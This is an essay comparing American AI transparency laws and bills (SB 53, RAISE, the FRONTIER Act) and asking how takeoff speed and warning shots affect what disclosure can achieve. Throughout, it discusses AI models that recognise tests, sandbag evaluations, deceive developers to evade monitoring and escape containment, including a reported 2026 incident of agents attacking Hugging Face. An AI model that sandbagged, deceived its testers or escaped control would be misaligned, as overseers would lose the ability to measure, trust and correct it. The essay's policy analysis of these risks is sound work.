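# How the Value of AI Transparency Mandates Depends on Takeoff Speed and Warning Shots

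## What a disclosure-only law requires, and why speed and visibility matter to it

AI transparency mandates require the companies building the most capable AI models to publish or report what they know about those models' dangers. California and New York enacted the first American ones in 2025. These laws apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and cover catastrophes rather than everyday harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the thresholds for catastrophe in the American bills at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

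A disclosure-only law is the lightest kind of transparency mandate. It requires developers to publish or report information, but it sets no safety standard and gives no one the power to stop a model. It can protect people only if someone acts on the information, which takes time and requires visible signs of danger.

The emphasis on disclosure grew out of the failure of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and then commissioned a report on frontier AI policy. The report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, a far lighter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

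### California's SB 53

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write and publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, which results would lead it to take precautions, how it protects the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and all that a thief would need to copy), and how it governs these decisions internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year, publish any material change within 30 days, and keep to what it has published. That last duty goes only slightly beyond disclosure, because the company writes the promises itself and the state has no say in whether they are strict enough.

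The second document is a report that the developer must publish for each new model, before or when it releases the model to outsiders. The report covers the model's intended uses, its restrictions, the risk assessments the company carried out and any part that outsiders played in them. A company that keeps a model in-house does not have to publish this report. It must still send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, by default every three months.

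The same agency receives incident reports. The relevant section of the statute, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident arose from internal use. The agency must review these reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the section does not let it order a company to do anything. The public sees very little of this because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the agency will publish a yearly account with anonymized totals.

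Much therefore depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 comparison of state and federal texts, notes that the state definitions require actual harm in cases where that month's federal draft did not. California does not require developers to report a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer must report this even without an injury, unless the behavior occurred in a test designed to provoke it.

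SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Developers may not retaliate against them, must tell them their rights, and must give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. Each violation of the law can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

### New York, Illinois and the question of audits

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, follow the same plan. Both cut the incident deadline to 72 hours, raise the top fine to $3 million for repeat violations, and require large developers to file details of their ownership with the state. RAISE has no whistleblower protection, according to CSIS. Illinois departs further from the plan by requiring large developers to undergo independent audits. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills also required audits, but the final texts only require developers to disclose whether they used an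 outside evaluator.

A mandatory audit changes what kind of law this is. Under SB 53, the state and the public learn what the company chose to investigate and then wrote down. An auditor sees records the company would not have published, talks to its staff, and can contradict it. If the auditor also judges whether the precautions are good enough, the law contains a safety standard, however loosely worded, and is no longer disclosure-only. An audit that checks only whether the company follows its own framework is closer to disclosure-only, but letting an inspector in is still a different duty from publishing a document. It fixes a specific weakness of disclosure, since without an audit readers mostly have to take the developer's word.

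### The federal proposals

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law of this kind. The first of the current proposals was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported its release on June 4 and a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Its disclosure duties resemble California's, including the 15-day deadline. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* also lists whistleblower protection, with reinstatement and double back pay, and audits by independent verification organizations. These are private bodies that the government would license to check large developers and assess whether their precautions are adequate. In return,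 the draft would have preempted, or overridden, for three years any state laws that specifically target the development of AI models.

After seven weeks of feedback on the draft, the sponsors introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. A press release archived by Capitol Releases describes the bill as an updated version of the draft's Commerce-focused portions, with narrower preemption and sharper provisions on audits and reporting. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

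The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report at release and tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, must also publish a framework, pass an independent compliance audit every year, and summarize the risks of their internal use for the Under Secretary, normally every three months. The framework must meet minimum requirements that the Under Secretary sets; SB 53 has no equivalent. The top tier starts at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending. Developers in this tier must retain a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months on whether the company achieves "acceptable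 levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this loose standard as mitigation adequate to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Section 8 goes further. If a verification organization concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who may suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary can act on a preliminary determination, and without prior notice if the danger is too imminent to allow it. This provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it based on new findings. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and a willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

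In return, Section 9(b) forbids states to adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for this ban. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of statute the ban targets. The bill has no whistleblower section, and employee protection is not among the three areas, so California's rules on retaliation would plausibly survive.

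| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | June draft (federal) | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Top fine for disclosure failures | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
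| Official can suspend a model | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The November 2026 midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the outline turns Section 9(b) into "floor preemption," which would leave more protective state laws in force. Ten days later the full text was still not public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays Politico's account that the revision would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on. The existing bill lapses in any case when the old Congress ends in early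 January, so someone will have to introduce a new one. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

No version of the leading federal bill is disclosure-only, but a bare disclosure rule remains a realistic outcome. California and New York both dropped mandatory audits from their bills before enacting them, and a federal bill could lose its audits and emergency powers in the same way. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard." States are also still drafting disclosure laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a bill that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew earlier in the year and plans to bring back. Under that bill, AI companies would have to make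 their safety protocols public and report incidents, and employees who speak up about problems would have legal protection.

### Speed, visibility and some terms

The effect of any of these laws depends partly on things legislatures don't control. One is takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Suppose AI systems match a competent human researcher in 2030. Each large developer will send California about forty quarterly summaries on internal risk before AI far surpasses every human if that takes another ten years, but only one if it takes three months.

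The value of a disclosure-only law also depends on whether there will be warning shots. A warning shot is a visible incident, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real while there is still time to act. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, gave an example in a July 2026 press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. She said an advanced AI system had that week broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch, and she called this exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." If nobody outside the company hears about an escape, it may alarm the company's engineers, but it gives lawmakers no reason to act.

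Threat models, which are specific accounts of the steps by which AI could cause a catastrophe, differ in how fast those steps happen and how visible they are. The federal bill's definition of catastrophic risk suggests several. In one, a model gives someone otherwise unavailable help with a biological weapon. Testers can look for that ability before release, and the person still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. In another, a model evades its developer's control. The signs may be faint, and the model may have helped hide them.

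That second story could happen entirely within internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often for AI research, before or without public release. For example, a company might train a strong new model and have it write code and run experiments for the next one for six months before any customer uses it. SB 53 would not require a public model report during those six months, though the Office of Emergency Services might receive two confidential summaries.

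### How a disclosure could lower risk

In the biological case, under a law like SB 53, certain things have to go right between the model acquiring the dangerous ability and somebody preventing its use.

1. *The danger is observable.* Some sign has to exist before the harm does. If the model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, a test can in principle bring that out. An ability that appears only once users combine the model with tools nobody had thought of leaves no sign for testers to find.

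2. *The developer observes it.* Someone has to run the right test, and early enough. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it looks for dangerous capabilities, and to pass on summaries of "any" assessments of internal risk. It does not tell the company which tests to run.

3. *The report is true.* This takes honesty, which fines, whistleblowers and auditors can all support. It also takes an accurate result, which is harder to legislate for. A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness, and then a scrupulous developer will publish a reassuring finding that happens to be wrong.

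4. *Someone understands it.* The report has to reach a reader who can tell an alarming result from a routine one. Companies may redact what they publish, and the most sensitive material goes to a disaster agency that may or may not have such a reader on staff.

5. *Someone can act.* Under a disclosure-only law no official can halt the model, so the action has to come from elsewhere. The company might hold the model back, perhaps because customers, investors or its own employees press it to. Police or federal agencies might use powers they have under other laws. Or legislators might write a stricter statute.

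6. *There is time.* The time between the first observable sign of a dangerous capability and the point at which it can cause a catastrophe is the response window. The time needed to detect the sign, report it, assess it and act on it is the response lag. Disclosure can prevent a catastrophe only if the lag is shorter than the window. The lag can be long. A risk that a developer discovers the day after sending a quarterly summary may wait three months for the next one, unless it turns into a reportable incident first. Legislation is slower: a year passed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signature on SB 53, and SB 53 is the lighter law.

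Every link has to hold, so the chances multiply. If each has a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain works about 53 percent of the time. If one link's chance drops to 10 percent, the figure falls to about 6 percent. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show why it matters which link is weak. Faster incident reporting does little about a danger that no test can detect. Better tests don't help much either if nobody who reads the results can act on them.

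A disclosure law can do some good before any outsider reads what is disclosed. A company that knows it will have to publish its test results may test more carefully, or add safeguards before release, to avoid publishing something embarrassing. In that case the developer itself understands the problem and acts on it, but it still has to be able to see the danger in time.

The first three links depend on visibility and the last depends on speed. Speed also affects the two between, because people who have to decide quickly understand less and agree on less. The simple thesis is therefore that disclosure-only laws reduce catastrophic risk most when dangerous capabilities grow gradually and visibly, and least when those capabilities arrive in sudden jumps, when models deceive the people testing them, or when timelines are short. A sudden jump leaves less time to respond. A deceptive model makes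 the developer's report inaccurate even if the developer is honest. Short timelines, meaning that the dangerous systems are only a year or two away, give a legislature little chance to turn what it learns into a stronger law before it needs one.

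## The view that disclosure should come first and stricter rules should follow the evidence

Many supporters of disclosure laws see them as a first step. They want governments to learn what AI models can do before deciding what developers must do about it, because they expect rules written without that knowledge to be bad.

Supporters of this view start from the evidence dilemma, a term from an international scientific review of AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts on thin evidence may choose useless measures, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm, especially if AI abilities improve in sudden leaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, used the dilemma to justify policies that generate evidence.

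SB 1047 shows how quickly an early rule can miss the models it is meant to cover. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the final training run for R1's base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out DeepSeek's other research costs, so it exaggerates how far the model fell below the cutoff, but California would have needed a new bill to change that cutoff.

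In *A Moving Target*, Leicht describes similar trouble with the European Union's AI Act. Its drafters first wrote it for finished AI products, then added last-minute rules for general-purpose models, with thresholds based on training computation. Developers then began getting better results by letting models compute longer while answering, which made the thresholds a poor fit too.

Leicht wrote in the summer of 2025, the day after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. He opposed the moratorium, but he also doubted that anyone knew enough to write comprehensive rules. He made an exception for transparency, because it is useful whichever technical approach prevails and helps policymakers work out which one they are facing. He also thought it risky to wait for AI's effects on jobs, growth or safety to appear. Waiting works if the effects build up gradually,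 but a new training method could change what models can do overnight.

SB 53 could also be badly targeted, since it too relies on a computation threshold, and Winter and Bullock expect such definitions to go out of date fairly quickly. But bad targeting would do less harm in a disclosure law, where it leads to some useless paperwork and misses some useful reports, than in a licensing rule, where it can keep good products off the market.

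### Trust but verify

The California report proposes resolving the dilemma with a "trust but verify" approach. Because developers know the most about their models, the state would let them design their own precautions, require them to publish what they are doing, and arrange for outsiders to check what they publish.

Bommasani and colleagues cited the history of other industries to argue that checking is needed. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and oil companies misrepresented what they knew about climate change while governments were deciding what to do. The researchers argued that the party with the best information may have reasons to withhold it, though they did not claim that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies. They therefore recommended whistleblower protection, legal protection for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

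They also argued that evidence can be gathered before anyone is harmed, through simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with older technologies. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode, they wrote, to predict reliably that it would do great harm.

The California report also contains a good example of disclosure informing policy. Between the draft of March 2025 and the final version in June, evidence grew that models could help novices with chemical or biological weapons. Much of it came from the developers' own publications. OpenAI, for example, reported in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, though no law required it to do so. These disclosures reached the people advising Newsom, but it is hard to say how much they influenced SB 53.

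In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, written partly by the same people. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, think the case for the law has become stronger. Models have since found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, so risks that were hypothetical when the law passed now have documented examples. The authors still call SB 53 only "a critical first step" and name three things that California has yet to do:

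- It needs a stronger system for evaluating and assessing models.
- It has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.
- It has to respond to recursive self-improvement, which could lead to an "intelligence explosion."

These are large concessions. The first two are about whether the state can detect the danger at all, and the last is about whether it will have time to respond.

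How much verification SB 53 provides is also disputed. Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives government no systematic way to do this. The group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state attorney general. The objection seems right about the statute, which makes outside evaluation optional. California now requires disclosure but has made only a modest start on verifying what companies disclose.

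### Building capacity while waiting

Winter and Bullock go further with a strategy they call radical optionality, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend lavishly on being able to regulate well later. They assume that AI could plausibly bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that any technology that powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight, and that building competent institutions takes years.

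The last assumption distinguishes this strategy from simply waiting. An agency can't recruit scarce experts or set up secure testing during an emergency. Winter and Bullock warn that if it starts only when the danger is unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed."

In their plan, disclosure therefore informs the government about current models and gives officials practice in handling such information before the stakes rise. They would send the sensitive details to a federal agency, because they think states generally lack the capacity to use them. Independent audits would come next, to check whether a company follows its safety plan and whether the plan is adequate. They also want flexible definitions, better-paid government experts and more federal testing. Given what is at stake, they would accept a 95 percent chance of wasting the money spent on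 a measure.

They claim that this approach "promises to work well in a wide variety of futures." If AI progress stalls, the public has lost some tax money, and if it speeds up, officials have information and staff. They chose not to recommend broader emergency powers because they worry that governments would abuse such powers. Yet they acknowledge that the classic catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping control, require quick executive action above all. Their plan would leave a government better informed in such a crisis but might not give it the power to stop it.

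They do suggest "if-then" rules, which a legislature passes now but which take effect only if a trigger occurs. This could avoid the delay of passing a law after the trigger. Leicht doubts such rules would work in practice. Companies can't tell when a rule with a vague trigger applies, and if the trigger is a specific test score, a developer could stay below it by making its model perform badly on purpose. Politicians also get little credit for a law that may have no effect for years.

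### A three-year learning period

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, wrote a version of this approach as a complete federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). The bill would protect developers from some state rules in the meantime. Its opening section states that prescriptive rules are not appropriate while a technology is "still nascent," and that ordinary liability law suits fast-changing AI better than licenses or fixed regulations.

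Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over the previous 36 months would have to publish a safety framework much like the one SB 53 requires, including what would make them stop training or releasing a model. The Federal Trade Commission could penalize violations. Ball's definition of a critical safety incident is usefully broader than California's because it includes the first time a model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold in the company's own framework, even if nobody has been hurt. However, the bill lets each company set its own reporting commitments and decide when to use outside assessors.

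In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for three years in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health and disclosure mandates. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase. Ball's list covers required disclosure of safety assessments, so it would apparently block laws like SB 53, but it does not mention binding safety standards for catastrophic risk. On the wording alone, a state might lose the power to require a safety report but keep the power to impose a safety standard, which is an odd result for a bill meant to put learning first.

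The draft does not tie the end of the learning period to what anyone has learned. The ban expires automatically, although Congress could act sooner. Ball himself has expressed unease about how little oversight exists. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he writes that the country relies mainly on "faith in the frontier labs" for the automation of AI research to go well.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a related case in its July 2025 proposal *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. It argued that the largest developers should meet transparency requirements while agreed safety standards and good evaluation methods are developed, which could take months or years. It warned against rigid government standards because testing methods go out of date within months. The proposed rule would have applied to Anthropic, but the company already published documents similar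 to those required, so it would have had to change less than a more secretive competitor.

### Why some expect there to be time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar policy conclusion from a different forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, they reject fast takeoff and expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did.

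"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Invention can be quick, but there are limits on how fast the other two stages can go. Factories took almost forty years after Edison's first central power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Adoption is even slower where errors are dangerous. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, and failures like that make institutions cautious.

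On this view, most risk comes from deploying AI, so society can see problems as they emerge and adapt to them. Narayanan and Kapoor call transparency "unconditionally helpful" and list reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. Their main strategy is resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm from any source.

The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, makes clear that the argument from slow adoption does not cover deliberate misuse. An attacker does not have to wait for an organization to adopt AI, and a criminal with a capable hacking model can use it the same day. For these cases the paper relies on defenders being able to keep up, for example by using AI to find flaws in hospital software or by screening orders for synthetic DNA. It also estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best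 closed ones by only a few months.

This changes who needs the information. A disclosure that a new model can break into power-grid software is most useful to grid operators, who can fix the software without waiting for Congress. SB 53's incident reports are confidential, so they may never reach those operators.

### When a report is worth having

These proposals share an argument about the value of information. A report has value only if it could change what someone does and arrives before they have to decide.

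Suppose a legislature is considering a strict safety rule for a new type of model. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the rule would cost society $20 billion in lost benefits. There is a 10 percent chance that the models are dangerous, in which case they will cause $100 billion of damage unless the rule is in place. Without more information, the legislature compares a certain cost of $20 billion with an expected loss of $10 billion and does not pass the rule.

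Now suppose developers must publish a test that shows whether the models are dangerous, early enough for the legislature to act. Nine times out of ten, the test finds no danger, and the legislature leaves the models alone without any loss. The other time, the legislature passes the rule, paying $20 billion to avoid $100 billion of damage. The expected loss falls from $10 billion to $2 billion, so publishing the test is worth $8 billion. The table changes one condition at a time and assumes that the test never raises a false alarm.

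| Chance of danger | Quality of the report | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Accurate and on time | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| 1% | Accurate and on time | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 20% | Accurate and on time | $20 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion |
| 90% | Accurate and on time | $20 billion | $18 billion | $2 billion |
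| 10% | Detects a real danger one time in four | $10 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | Too late to act on | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 |

The report is most useful when the legislature puts the chance of danger at 20 percent, because acting and waiting then look equally good. At 90 percent, the legislature would pass the rule without a report, so a report would mainly help it avoid an unnecessary rule. The case for disclosure first is therefore strongest for someone who is unsure about the danger, thinks tests can find it, and expects to have time to act afterward.

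A report can also do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose the chance of danger is 30 percent, high enough that the legislature would have passed the rule without a report, at a cost of $20 billion. If developers then publish the test that catches only one danger in four, and legislators treat a clean result as proof of safety, the expected loss rises from $20 billion to $24 billion.

Disclosure costs little, which is much of why it appeals to people with different forecasts. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Even a poor test would justify that expense if legislators understood its limits. But a policy can be worth its cost and still be far from sufficient. With the test that detects one danger in four, society still expects to lose $8 billion of the original $10 billion.

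### The assumptions about speed, visibility and honesty

Narayanan and Kapoor's version depends most on slow change. Decades of gradual adoption elsewhere would not stop a company from causing a catastrophe with a model it used only internally. Ball's version works only if dangerous capabilities stay manageable for about three years or Congress moves faster than it usually does. "Trust but verify" and Anthropic's proposal require enough time to turn early evidence into better standards. Radical optionality depends less on slow change because it calls for building institutions in advance, but those institutions would still need time to form and legal authority to act.

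All versions of this view assume that some sign of danger will appear before the worst harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliable systems to fail at minor tasks before anyone trusts them with important ones. Ball prefers liability law, so his version needs that sign to be an injury, since courts mostly act after one. Developers can learn from liability for small accidents, but liability can't compensate for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company responsible. Radical optionality doesn't require knowing in advance which danger will appear, but the government still needs some sign of it before it can respond.

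A company's honesty matters most where it checks itself, as companies largely would under Ball's bill and do under SB 53. Winter and Bullock's version relies less on good faith because it includes audits, but audits help less if the model itself misleads everyone who tests it. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described evidence that models can recognize when they are being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect developers to have the advantage because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

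## The view that disclosure comes too late and shows too little

Skeptics of disclosure-only laws doubt that a useful report will arrive in time to prevent a catastrophe. Many of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose leaders expect that if anyone uses current methods to build AI much smarter than humans, it will kill everyone. Others are less pessimistic but think publishing plans and test results isn't enough.

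Skeptics make three arguments that people often conflate. Dangerous abilities may appear so suddenly that no report precedes them. A deceptive model may make an honest company's report false. And even a true, early report may achieve nothing if the most dangerous systems are so close that nobody is ready to act. These problems need different remedies. An audit can catch a company that lies, but it can't find signs of danger that don't exist yet. An official who has the power to stop a model won't do so if everyone believes the model is safe.

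### Danger without a precursor

Safety testers often assume that a model will learn an easier version of a dangerous skill first. They look for these easier versions, called precursor capabilities, as a signal to prepare. For example, a model that can find simple software flaws might come before one that can hack a power company.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), two MIRI researchers, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that developers have little support for assuming that tests will detect a precursor skill before the dangerous skill appears. The precursor might appear only shortly before the dangerous skill, so that both arrive between two rounds of testing. Or the same improvement in training might produce both at once.

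Suppose a company tests its best model every six months. If the precursor appears nine months before the dangerous skill, a test will catch it at least three months ahead. If it appears only two months before, a test will fall between the two about one time in three. More frequent testing would improve those odds, but it wouldn't help if the precursor and the skill appeared at the same time.

Sudden jumps matter less when the danger is misuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough testing of a finished model could still reveal a dangerous skill before release, and the company could then keep the model in-house. But a model that acts against its developer could escape control earlier, during training or internal use. California's public model report, due at release, would then come too late.

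*Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the old assumption of no warning has weakened, because AI abilities have developed unevenly and takeoff may turn out to be slow. Barnett and Thiergart claim only that nobody can guarantee a precursor, so their argument also leaves room for warnings, and a sign that appears only half the time is still worth reporting.

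### An honest report that is false

A company can publish a false result without lying. A model that completes a task clearly has the ability to do it, but one that fails may have been tested the wrong way. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a hacking test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, and it exploited 71 percent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them within several attempts. A company that had published 5 percent as the model's limit would have badly understated what it could do.

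Deception makes this harder to fix. A model with goals its developer did not intend might perform poorly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can sometimes train a model to show its full ability, but they need examples of good performance, which nobody has for a kind of cyberattack that no human has invented. Testers can also set traps in which the model seems able to do harm unobserved. Harmful behavior reveals a problem, but good behavior may only mean that the model recognized the trap.

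A disclosure of danger is therefore much more credible than a disclosure of safety. Barnett and Thiergart still value tests because tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do and give governments shared facts to argue from. They write that tests can indicate "the latest point at which action must be taken," but they would not rely on tests as the main way to make AI safe.

This argument also weakens the case for laws that go beyond disclosure. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, for example, depends on a verification organization noticing the danger. If the model has fooled the organization's testers, they will have no evidence to refer. To solve this problem, a law would have to change what happens when evidence is missing.

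Barnett and Thiergart had proposed such a change in an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024). Developers would have to disclose and justify the assumptions behind their tests. Development would stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if a developer could not adequately justify an assumption. A company reporting that its model can't hack a power grid would have to explain why the model could not be sandbagging, whereas under SB 53 it can publish the result and continue development. They object only to relying on disclosure alone. Their own proposal requires it, since a regulator can't judge assumptions it never sees.

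### A true report that nobody is ready to act on

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) built his argument on a 1968 psychology experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire as the room began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but only 10 percent responded when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

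Yudkowsky thinks the students worried more about looking foolish than about the fire. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels silly walking out. He predicts that there will never be such an alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. He says there may be many warning signs, but some respected expert will always be able to explain them away.

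Even leading experts can be wrong about how close a technology is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

Yudkowsky was writing about whether people would agree that general AI was near, but his argument also applies to disclosure laws, because a law can show people more evidence without making them agree on what it means. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a similar point, calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." Since the catastrophe didn't happen that time, someone can always call the event a minor bug. If the dangerous system is twenty years away, people might settle the argument by watching what happens next, but if it is two years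 away, they might still be arguing when it arrives.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practiced since childhood. Governments could likewise decide in advance which test results should trigger action, and rehearse the response. The "if-then" rules that Winter and Bullock suggest would do part of this.

Yudkowsky's prediction also looks a little too strong after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot." The AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation used the same phrase and urged the federal government to act. A developer and one of the industry's critics therefore agreed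 that there had been a warning, though they were still far from agreeing on a law. The technology newsletter Platformer noted that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail. A less forthcoming company might have disclosed too little for outsiders to reach the same agreement.

### Warnings that lead to the wrong response

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares point out that models have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests. These warnings drew little concern, partly because the attempts were rare and the situations contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each slightly better attempt to seem like old news until one succeeds.

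Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to blame the wrong thing. An AI that can defeat humanity won't make a clumsy attempt first, so any visible disaster will probably come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say the world urgently needs better AI for defense.

A large shock also doesn't guarantee a sensible response. Nate Soares's *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) uses the COVID-19 pandemic as its example. The later supplement adds that research to make viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak as the pandemic's cause. But it also notes that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A shock can therefore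 lead to drastic action if powerful people have a plan ready, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prepare now.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post by MIRI researchers, turns these worries into a list of conditions a warning shot must meet to work. It has to be likely to happen, early enough, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a suitable policy ready.

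The researchers think a pandemic could easily fail this test. It would certainly shock people, but they might never learn that AI had helped cause it. The AI company might have deleted the relevant conversations or might prefer to hide them, and the attacker might have used a freely downloadable model. A cyberattack on water or power supplies would be easier to link to AI, but people are used to cyberattacks and might respond by buying more AI for defense. The researchers conclude that it is "quite plausible" that no warning shot will bring an adequate response.

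Disclosure could help establish blame. If a company found the conversations behind an attack that hurt people, an incident-reporting law could force it to tell the government. A disclosure law could do little about the rest of the checklist.

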